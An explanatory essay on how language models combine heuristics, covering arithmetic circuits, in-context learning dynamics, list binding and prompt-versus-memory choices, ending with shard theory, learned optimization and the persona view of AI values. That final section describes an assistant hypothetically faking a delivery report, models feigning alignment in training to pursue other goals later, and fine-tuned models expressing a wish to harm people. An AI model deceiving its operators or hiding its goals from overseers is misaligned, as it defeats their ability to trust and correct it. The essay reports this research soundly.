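One neuron in Llama 3 was highly active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a pattern in one of the two numbers in the subtraction, such as whether it was even. None of these neurons can solve the problem alone, but together they can single out the right answer. The following example uses the range from 150 to 180 and three invented rules, each of which adds one point to the answers it favours.

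| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **3** |

The correct answer, 158, wins although none of the rules identifies it. This is blending, because several heuristics contribute to one response.

In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to solve most problems. Nikankin and colleagues were able to classify 91 percent of these neurons by type of rule. They then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the disabled rule applied, and generally fell less on other problems. Disabling neurons of several types that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much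 more.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong. The model had more neurons with relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Its errors therefore seem to come from rules that are unreliable or too weak, rather than from having too few. In Pythia, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, the same kind of mechanism was already at work at the earliest point where the model was good at arithmetic, and it did not replace another method.

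These results depend on what counts as a rule and on how the models read numbers. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and they assigned a neuron to a type if the match exceeded 60 percent. The models they studied read numbers up to a limit (1,000 in Llama 3) as single units. A model that reads each digit separately could more easily learn the column-by-column method that children use.

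### Two paths to one sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They built a second network that imitates the model but has more interpretable components, called features. One group of features estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another group worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

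In a companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers suppressed features on each path. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model output 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size left the last-digit path alone, so the two paths are at least partly separable. The exact errors are harder to predict. The answer 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9 instead of to 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but it produced 91.

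The companion paper also explains why a network needs narrow intermediate rules at all. Before deciding whether to become active, a feature adds up separate contributions from its inputs. If g(*a*, *b*) is the total it receives for *a* + *b*, then

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature becomes active whenever its total is positive, and it should detect sums equal to 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one total on the right must then be positive too, which means the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those equals 5. A network can avoid this error by first recognising particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9, and only then working out a property of the sum.

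A narrow rule can still apply in many kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who knew this heuristic only from written sums would not have expected it to affect a citation.

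When asked how it had solved the problem, Haiku described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, and didn't mention the two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations in their training data, and learn to do arithmetic through a separate process.

### Many rules or one algorithm

Other researchers describe addition in language models as a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining angles, as one does when moving the hand of a clock. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the angle for a number *a* is 2π*a*/T, so

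angle for *a* + angle for *b* = 2π(*a* + *b*)/T = angle for (*a* + *b*)

Numbers can be added as angles on a circle. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. They add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4, so the last digit of the sum is 4. *a geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a module that adds in a similar way on several circles in parallel, including ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same positions on these three circles, so a model also needs a longer circle or an estimate of size to tell them apart. Goodfire argues that the same module helps a model work out months, and tested this by changing the module's activity along all the circles at once.

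The companion paper to Lindsey and colleagues' article treats the two descriptions as largely compatible. A circle with a period of 10 does much the same job as the features for last digits, and circles with longer periods help represent a number's size. But some of Haiku's important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't correspond to any circle. The paper also says that its features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

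This resembles the dispute over whether people have a toolbox or an adjustable spanner, but with models, researchers can also use ablation to settle it. Damaging a circle that a model uses should cause a similar kind of error in every sum, whereas damaging a narrow rule should mainly affect the sums to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues observed uneven damage, which is evidence that the models they tested use narrow rules, although rules based on remainders, such as whether a number is even, would be hard to tell apart from circles.

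A network can also learn an exact algorithm. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out which algorithms it used. They then copied this network into a larger one, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both operations. Training can therefore produce more than a collection of rough rules, but these networks were trained only on arithmetic, so a general language model may add differently.

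### Three statistics behind word predictions

Arithmetic and grammar are small parts of what a language model does. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked how well a few simple statistics could explain its predictions in general. They analysed 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of training, with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For each snapshot, they looked for the weights *a*, *b* and *c* that best fitted the probabilities it gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences:

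log(model's probability) ≈ *a* · log(word frequency) + *b* · log(5-gram probability) + *c* · similarity + constant

The 5-gram probability estimates how likely the word is to follow the previous four words, based on counts from a large collection of text. Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it.

The mix changed in much the same way in every model. At first, models learned to favour common words and words related to the context. Then word frequency lost influence, while the influence of the previous four words rose sharply. Finally, these influences levelled off. Larger models moved further from word frequency than smaller ones.

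The formula fit best early in training, when frequency had its greatest influence. At that point it explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions, depending on the model. The fit then declined, most of all in the largest models, which were starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard tests. After the first steps of training, the three statistics always explained at least half of the variation.

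This is weaker evidence for a repertoire of heuristics than the ablation experiments. Any system that predicts text well will give high probabilities to common words and phrases. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the model computes these statistics separately. The formula also uses the same weights for every word at a given stage of training, so it can describe how the blend changes as a model learns, but not whether a trained model changes it from one sentence to the next.

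Variation between networks can go unnoticed because networks that agree closely on ordinary text may still follow different rules on unusual text. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small models of three designs. After the first 80 steps, any two models' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 at each step. But Qin and colleagues found that models with identical scores on familiar questions could give opposite answers to unfamiliar ones.

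### Whether heuristics are all there is

Findings like these have encouraged a stronger thesis, that a model is nothing but a "bag of heuristics". On this view, every answer, including any that looks like general reasoning, comes from combining many simple functions learned from the training data, with later layers using the results of earlier ones. This would explain why a model can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. It would also explain why disabling one part often does little harm, since other heuristics may lead to the same answer.

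The main objection is that the term "heuristic" is too loose to make the thesis testable. Any calculation consists of simple steps. A computer processor is made of logic gates that each follow a trivial rule, but a program that does exact long division on it is an algorithm by any ordinary standard. If a heuristic can be any simple function, and a model can have any number of them in any arrangement, then no discovery about a model could count against the thesis. Psychologists face the same problem when they explain every new choice by adding another heuristic to the toolbox.

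Researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to decode words in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A model that relied on memorised patterns should do best with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the internet, while one that worked through the alphabet step by step should do best with small shifts. GPT-4 was unusually good at a shift of 13, but it was also better at small shifts than at most large ones. Some researchers took this as evidence of real, if error-prone, reasoning. Others replied that a model could have simple rules for moving a letter one place and a limited ability to chain them. Both accounts fit the results, and the second is hard to distinguish from an algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes.

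The thesis becomes testable if its supporters say how large a heuristic can be and how independent it has to be of the others. For example, they could require that each heuristic depends directly on fewer than five others and passes on no more than 30 bits. They could also require that disabling one leaves the rest working. The arithmetic neurons partly meet this last requirement, because disabling one type of rule mostly affected the problems it applied to. The rule that BERT uses for difficult sentence pairs does not meet it, because that rule fails without the core heads. Supporters could reply that the core and the heads that depend on it form one large heuristic, but they would then have to explain how it is still a simple rule.

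## How context changes the weight of each heuristic

When a network contains several heuristics, its answer depends on how much influence each one has in the current context. A weighted sum describes this in general terms:

output(x, c) = Σ_k w_k(c) · h_k(x)

Here x is the problem, c is the context, and h_k(x) is the answer that heuristic *k* would give by itself. In a language model, each answer is a set of probabilities for the possible next words. The weights w_k(c) add up to 1, and the selector is the rule that produces them. Switching is the special case in which one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0.

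If the weights follow Bayes' rule, each is proportional to a prior multiplied by a measure of fit:

w_k(c) ∝ prior_k × P(c | k)

The prior is heuristic *k*'s weight before any evidence from the context. P(c | k) is how likely this context would be if *k* were the appropriate heuristic. Heald and colleagues' theory of movement has the same form, with remembered corrections in place of heuristics.

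### Blending that looks like switching

Suppose a network has two heuristics, A and B, with prior odds of 9 to 1 for A. The context can contain several independent cues, each three times as likely if B is appropriate. Each cue that appears then divides the odds for A by three.

| Cues in the context | Odds, A to B | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
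| 3 | 1 to 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 90% |

Each cue adds the same amount to the log odds for B, so B's weight follows an S-shaped curve as cues accumulate. The weight changes most near even odds, where one cue moves it by 25 percentage points, compared with 15 points each for the first and fourth cues.

Suppose that A favours Hamburg and B favours Cologne, and that the network always gives its most probable answer. Its answer is Hamburg with one cue and Cologne with three. Someone who saw only these answers would probably conclude that the network had switched heuristics, although the weights changed gradually. A single strong cue can have a similar effect. If it were 81 times as likely under B as under A, it would move the odds from 9 to 1 for A to 9 to 1 for B.

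Researchers can often tell blending from switching by looking at the probabilities behind a model's answers. If each heuristic is certain of its own answer, a network that blends them gives Hamburg a probability of 75 percent on every prompt with one cue, while a network that switches between them gives it nearly 100 percent on some of these prompts and nearly 0 on others. The average could be 75 percent in both cases, so researchers have to compare individual prompts. This is harder with people, who reveal one choice at a time.

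### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested a formula of this kind on small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They trained each network on a fixed set of tasks drawn at random from a much wider range. The network saw a sequence of examples from one task and had to predict what came next.

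They compared the networks with two ideal methods. The memorising predictor assumes the current task is one from the training collection and works out which. The generalising predictor assumes only that the task comes from the wider range. Unlike take-the-best, each makes the best possible use of the evidence under its own assumption, so neither is a heuristic in the same sense. But the two can disagree, so the same question arises of how much weight each one has.

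| Task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour of the next ball from an urn | Works out which training urns the balls probably came from | Counts the colours drawn so far |
| Predict a number from earlier pairs of inputs and outputs | Weighs up the linear formulas used in training | Fits a new linear formula to the pairs |
| Label a noisy copy of an item | Compares it with the items used in training | Compares it with the labelled items in the prompt |

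To compare the memorising and generalising predictors, suppose a network was trained on two urns of red and blue balls, one 80 percent red and the other 20 percent. The network is then given six red balls and four blue ones. This result is 16 times as likely from the first urn as from the second, so the memorising predictor gives the next ball a 76 percent chance of being red. The generalising predictor adds one to each count, which gives 7 out of 12, or 58 percent. If the balls come from a new urn that is 60 percent red, the generalising predictor is much closer. More evidence doesn't help the memorising predictor. After 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, it assigns nearly all the probability to the 80 percent urn, so it gives the next ball almost an 80 percent chance of being red.

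Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 4,096 and compared the networks with the memorising and generalising predictors throughout training. Networks trained on few tasks came to behave like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many came to behave like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalised and then gradually shifted to memorising, which made them worse at new tasks.

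### Why generalising comes first

The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training tasks, so it may seem odd that training produces the other one first. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss (the average error on the training data) and complexity. If M is the memorising predictor and G the generalising one, the network's output is

output = w · M + (1 − w) · G, with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

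where η is the logarithm of the odds for memorising:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, L is a predictor's loss and K is its complexity. The first term is the evidence from training, which grows as training continues. The second is the prior, which favours the simpler predictor.

In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it. No one can compute this length in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and data and measured the compressed size. The memorising predictor needs a table of every training urn, so its size increases with the number of urns, while the generalising predictor needs no such table.

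As an invented example, suppose α is 0.5, γ times the difference in loss is 0.02, and the complexity term is 4. After 10,000 steps, η is 2 − 4 = −2 and the memorising predictor has a weight of 12 percent. Its weight rises to 50 percent after 40,000 steps and 88 percent after 90,000. If a larger collection of tasks doubled the complexity term to 8, the weight would not reach 50 percent until step 160,000, making the generalising phase four times as long.

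The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to 80 percent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. Across the three tasks, the formula's predicted weight for memorising correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks were to the memorising predictor. The formula also predicted the networks' individual outputs well. For example, it explained 97 percent of the variation in the task with number pairs. They made these predictions without looking inside the networks.

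The formula fit less well in the longest runs. With 256 and 512 urns, networks moved more slowly towards memorising than predicted. The formula also doesn't apply at the very beginning of training, when a network resembles neither predictor.

This trade-off resembles the one between accuracy and effort in theories of how people choose a strategy. But people spend effort each time they use a strategy, whereas complexity in this formula affects how readily training produces a predictor.

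### What training sets and what the prompt sets

The formula for η does not include the prompt. Training alone sets the weights on the memorising and generalising predictors, so they are the same for every prompt. The prompt matters only inside each predictor, where it determines which training urns are plausible and how many balls of each colour there are.

Suppose training has given the memorising predictor a weight of 25 percent. In the example with six red balls out of ten, the network's prediction for red is 0.25 × 76 + 0.75 × 58, or about 63 percent. With 60 red balls out of 100, it is about 65 percent. The prediction changes because the two predictors' answers change, while their weights stay the same. The close fit is therefore good evidence that a network can blend two methods, but not that context changes the blend. Also, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences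 from familiar tasks.

In larger language models, the prompt can change the weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models with 7 to 9 billion weights up to 128 examples of a behaviour that they would not normally show. In one test, the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had exchanged meanings, so the usual way of labelling a sentence was wrong. The log odds for the new behaviour were roughly

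log odds = b + γ · n^(1−α)

where n is the number of examples in the prompt. Here b is the prior, which comes from training, and the second term is the evidence from the prompt. If α is 0.5, for instance, 16 examples provide only four times as much evidence as one. This differs from the invented cues above, which all counted equally.

The formula also had a term for steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. Steering changed the log odds by an amount that didn't depend on the prompt, as a change in the prior would. On five sets of yes-or-no questions, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual ones. These predictions covered steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula, but not new kinds of behaviour. The formula also describes a model's average behaviour over many prompts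 better than its response to a particular one.

### Four algorithms in competition

Wurgaft and colleagues built on *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), in which Park, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them.

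A network can approach this task in four ways. It can identify which training chain the sequence came from or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. In either case, it can use how often each state occurs or how often each state follows another. Park and colleagues used two tests to distinguish these algorithms. The first shuffles the sequence, which destroys information about which state follows which, so it should mainly affect algorithms that use the order. The second tests the network on a new chain. If the network relies on its training chains, its predictions should resemble those chains more than they resemble a random set of chains.

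A weighted sum of the four algorithms, fitted to each network at each stage of training, matched the network's predictions almost perfectly. With 64 training chains, the network first counted single states. It then began to estimate transitions from the sequence, which works well on new chains, but after about 1,000 steps it gradually returned to relying on the training chains.

Weights fitted only to familiar chains predicted how the network's performance on new chains would rise and fall. The loss on familiar chains could decline smoothly while performance on new chains changed greatly. This is promising for forecasting, but it depended on having the right list of algorithms and on new chains that came from the same random process as the training chains. Park and colleagues also had to fit new weights for every condition, whereas the later formula covers all of them with only three numbers.

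They also report that prompt length can change which algorithm dominates, sometimes abruptly. It is therefore unlikely that each algorithm generally keeps the same weight across prompts, even in small networks.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether every network that generalises will eventually start to memorise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced a different circuit for each of the four algorithms and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the first, networks memorise without first using transitions to generalise. Between the two, they generalise for a time and then memorise. The generalising phase becomes about four times as long whenever the distance to the second threshold halves. Gibson and colleagues expect networks above the second threshold to generalise indefinitely,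 because they can't store so many chains.

Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) presents a mathematical model that could reconcile the two findings. In that model, networks inevitably switch to memorising as the training data grow, unless their size or length of training is limited. A small network with many chains to store may have reached such a limit.

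### Where an item stands in a list

The position of an item in a prompt can also determine how a language model finds it. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of pairs, such as people and what they love, asked about one pair, and distinguished three mechanisms for finding the answer. The positional mechanism finds it by the pair's place in the list, such as second. The lexical mechanism finds it by the name in the question that it is paired with. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

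Normally all three lead to the same answer, so the model's replies don't show which one it used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an interchange intervention to make them lead to different answers. They ran the model on two prompts and copied its internal activity at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
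| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without the intervention, the answer to the first prompt is tea. With it, the answer should become jam if the copied activity means "the second pair", ale if it means "whatever goes with Ann", or pie if it points to the word "pie".

In the last case, the researchers might have copied the finished answer. To test this, they changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. The model did not output "cod" when they copied activity from the same layer as before, but it did when they used the next layer. This suggests that the earlier layer held a pointer and the later one held the answer itself.

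In Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer for the first and last pairs in a list of 20. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the position it indicated. With three items in each group instead of two, the lexical mechanism mattered most when the question was about the last item, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when it was about the first. A transformer can only draw information from earlier words, so the first item can't contain information about the ones that follow it.

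Gur-Arieh and colleagues described this with a weighted sum. The score for the item in group *i* is

score(i) = w_pos · bell curve around i_P + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate, and each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bell curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. They fitted the formula to 70 percent of 8,000 combinations of the three positions and kept half of the rest for the final test.

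The table shows how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's own, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

| Formula | Question about first item | Question about last item |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional one | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical one | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive one | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.45 |

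Exact position alone scored 0.44 on average, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). Earlier researchers thought models relied mainly on position, partly because they had tested short lists of two or three pairs.

The pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the researchers fitted the full formula only to two of the smaller ones. The mechanisms' weights also changed when the researchers put unrelated sentences between the items. The formula remained accurate with smaller amounts of this filler, but with 10,000 words or word fragments of it, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Weights measured only on short prompts would therefore have been wrong for long ones.

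Position doesn't affect every mechanism in this way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar U-shaped pattern in CodeLlama-13B for the information that an object is in a box, but the success of interventions on the information that someone has removed an object varied little with position.

### Following the prompt or relying on memory

A change in wording can affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims, such as that grass is purple, and then asked questions such as what colour grass is. They presented the same claim either as definite or as an unverified rumour. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the prompt 90 percent of the time when the claim was presented as definite and 14 percent of the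 time when it was presented as a rumour.

To see how this works, Shih and colleagues compared the models' internal activity for true claims worded as definite statements and as rumours. They then exchanged the component that differed between the two wordings across pairs of prompts with false claims. The exchange reproduced 68 percent of the effect of the wording in Qwen, 56 percent in a Llama model and 30 percent in an OLMo model, while exchanging random components had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to use this component when they weigh the prompt against memory, although other parts must contribute too.

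The effect depended on some details of the prompt. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made only about one percentage point of difference, but in questions about countries, adding redundant statements that left the facts and correct answers unchanged reduced the effect of authority from 45 to 12 points. The component also differed between tasks. In questions about materials, the component for colours reproduced only 9 percent of the effect, while one found with the material questions reproduced 57 percent.

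### People and networks on the same task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, compared how training affects people and small transformers. In their experiments, 530 people saw an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven numbers, and had to choose a number. The same image also appeared in the ring, and the correct number was always three steps clockwise from that copy. No one told participants this rule, but they learned after each attempt whether they had been right. They could discover the rule or memorise which number went with each image.

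The researchers varied how often images were repeated. In the most diverse version, each of the 150 training trials had a different central image. In the most repetitive version, the same image appeared in 139 trials. Two tests then distinguished use of the rule from use of memory. One used new images, for which only the rule works, and the other used familiar images without a match in the ring, for which only memory works. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

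| Training | New images: people | New images: networks | Memory test: people | Memory test: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 86% | about 100% | 7% | about 10% |
| Most repetitive | 17% | about 10% | 97% | about 100% |

People's accuracy at the end of training was about the same in all groups, so it didn't show what they had learned. When the rule and memory gave different answers, both people and networks generally used the rule after diverse training and memory after repetitive training. The high scores on the memory test are less impressive than they look because the test repeated images as often as the training did. Someone who remembered only the most common image could have got more than 90 percent right.

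Few individuals learned both methods from these versions of the training. But when half of the trials were diverse and half repetitive, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 networks did well on both tests. A mixture of data can therefore give one learner two ways of solving the same problem. We can ask how context changes the weight of each method only for these learners, because the training largely determined which method the others had.

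People and networks differed when the two kinds of trial came one after the other. People who began with diverse images did better on new images than people who began with repeated ones, and they remembered familiar images equally well. Networks tended to forget the first method while learning the second. They also trained on far more examples, 640,000 compared with at most 150 for each person. So the mix of examples has a similar effect on what people and networks learn, but this doesn't show that they learn by the same process.

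### From small networks to large models

The weight of each heuristic is easier to measure in experiments with small networks because researchers know what the network could have learned. Park and colleagues could list four algorithms, and Wurgaft and colleagues could count the training tasks. No one has a comparable list for a large language model, and its training text doesn't divide neatly into tasks. Researchers therefore can't use the values of α, β and γ from a network trained on urns to predict what a large model will do.

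The general form has more support. Weighted sums described two different kinds of behaviour in language models with billions of parameters, and the pattern in the lists of pairs appeared even in models with 72 billion. But these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the researchers chose situations with two or three identifiable alternatives, whereas a model may have many more options in an ordinary conversation.

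The change from generalising to memorising is also less orderly outside small experiments. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports tests of language models at different stages of training, using eight sets of texts with reversed labels, such as positive reviews labelled negative. The models often switched back and forth between following the examples in the prompt and giving the usual labels, possibly because the two heuristics had nearly equal weight, so small changes during training could repeatedly reverse the most probable answer.

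Model size may also have opposite effects in different settings. In the small experiments, wider networks were more likely to memorise their training tasks. But on film reviews with reversed labels, small language models consistently kept to the usual meanings, while large ones often followed the prompt. A forecaster who knew only the first result would have predicted the second wrongly. The results may differ because memorising thousands of training tasks takes a lot of capacity, whereas the link between praise and the label "positive" is simple and common enough in ordinary text for even a small model to learn.

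## Values and personas that change with context

The heuristics described so far solve tasks, such as adding two numbers or labelling a review. Models also choose between aims, as when an assistant can either finish a job on time or be honest about a mistake. If a model consistently favours one kind of outcome, people say it has values. Values raise the same problem as take-the-best and tallying, because several sets of values can fit everything a model did in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

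Suppose a developer trains an assistant in conversations and rewards it for being helpful and honest. A company then uses it to order stock overnight, with nobody watching. The assistant is about to miss a target and could hide this with a false delivery report. Shard theory, the single-goal view and the persona view give different accounts of what it will do.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022, originally to explain how people acquire values. In their view, a value is a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that past rewards formed and certain contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain registers the smile as a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell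 a joke. The person is then more likely to have these thoughts in similar situations.

A shard can involve planning as well as reflexes. The essay *shard theory is it true for humans* retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, move around looking for it, and work out where it might be. When several shards are active, each raises the probability of plans that serve it. The person's choice depends on which shards the situation has activated and how strongly.

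The best argument for the theory comes from how reinforcement works. In reinforcement learning, a model tries responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A reward mainly strengthens whatever computations were active just before it, so what the model learns is tied to the situation it was in at the time. Nothing in this process ensures that the outcomes a model favours in one kind of situation match those it favours in another. Developers often train AI models by reinforcement, so the theory might apply to them too.

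A common objection to shard theory is that anyone can divide an agent's behaviour into fragments, even if the agent always pursues one goal. The theory must therefore include the stronger claim that the fragments favour different outcomes. If they do, a change of context could change what the agent works towards as well as how it does so.

### A single learned goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered the possibility that training produces a network that searches, meaning that it compares possible plans and picks the one that scores highest on an objective represented inside it. This is a claim about how the network works rather than what it achieves, since a bottle cap can keep water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

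A network can learn a different objective from the one the developer rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, a program with the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door, much as the CoinRun program ran past the coin.

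Why would training produce search instead of a large set of heuristics? Hubinger and colleagues' main argument is that heuristics have to be prepared in advance for every kind of situation, while search can work on whichever one comes up. They express this in a simple model. Let P be the total effort that goes into training, N the number of kinds of situation that each need a different response, and *x* the amount of search the network does in each. Training a network to search this much uses up f(*x*) of the effort, and the rest goes into heuristics for the N situations. The best amount of search is the value of *x* that maximises

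(P − f(*x*)) / N + *x*

If P is 10,000 and f(*x*) is *x*², for example, the best values are as follows.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Contribution of prepared heuristics | Contribution of search (*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,999.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 495 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

Search is hardly worth learning when there are only two kinds of situation, but with 200, heuristics alone would contribute only 50 in each, so it is better to put all the effort into search. The model exaggerates the advantage of search by assuming that the situations have nothing in common, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of its assumptions are questionable. They also argue that training tends to favour compact solutions. For example, a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to write down than every turn in one long maze.

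If this is right, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is in one respect easier to predict, because the network computes its actions from its objective and so should pursue that objective in new situations too. A forecaster who knew the objective would need to know little about the network's training. But Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. They also thought that most networks of the time were probably collections of finely tuned heuristics.

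Behaviour that varies with context isn't by itself evidence against a single goal. Someone who wants only money may be generous in public and mean in private. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more worrying case, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training because this serves a different goal, which it pursues later. Good behaviour so far is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't doing this. In the 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

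### The persona view

A language model first learns to predict text with a huge number of authors and characters. To continue a story well, it has to represent what its characters believe and want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that this gives the model a repertoire of personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They also argue that users of Claude are talking mainly to this character.

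To predict the effect of a training example on this view, one asks what sort of character would respond that way and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. Suppose a model gives the Assistant a 95 percent chance of being a careful programmer, a 4 percent chance of being a careless one and a 1 percent chance of being malicious. Suppose these characters would add a security flaw that nobody asked for 0.1, 10 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. By Bayes' rule, a single example of such code changes the chances to about 10, 40 and 50 percent. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters might have supplied it, and the example would have changed the chances very little.

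Real models behave in roughly this way. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This side effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. A model can also learn a persona's behaviour from descriptions, without any demonstrations. After researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, the model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

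There is also evidence from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, researchers found a component that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction existed before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant end of the direction, and it then behaved less like an assistant, although nobody had trained it to respond to this cue.

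Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the traits of its Assistant persona explain. At one extreme, the network could be like a simulator with no aims of its own, and at the other, it could have its own aims and play the Assistant only while this served them. Between these, a simple selector might choose among personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. Marks and colleagues think such a selector might not work far outside the situations it was trained on.

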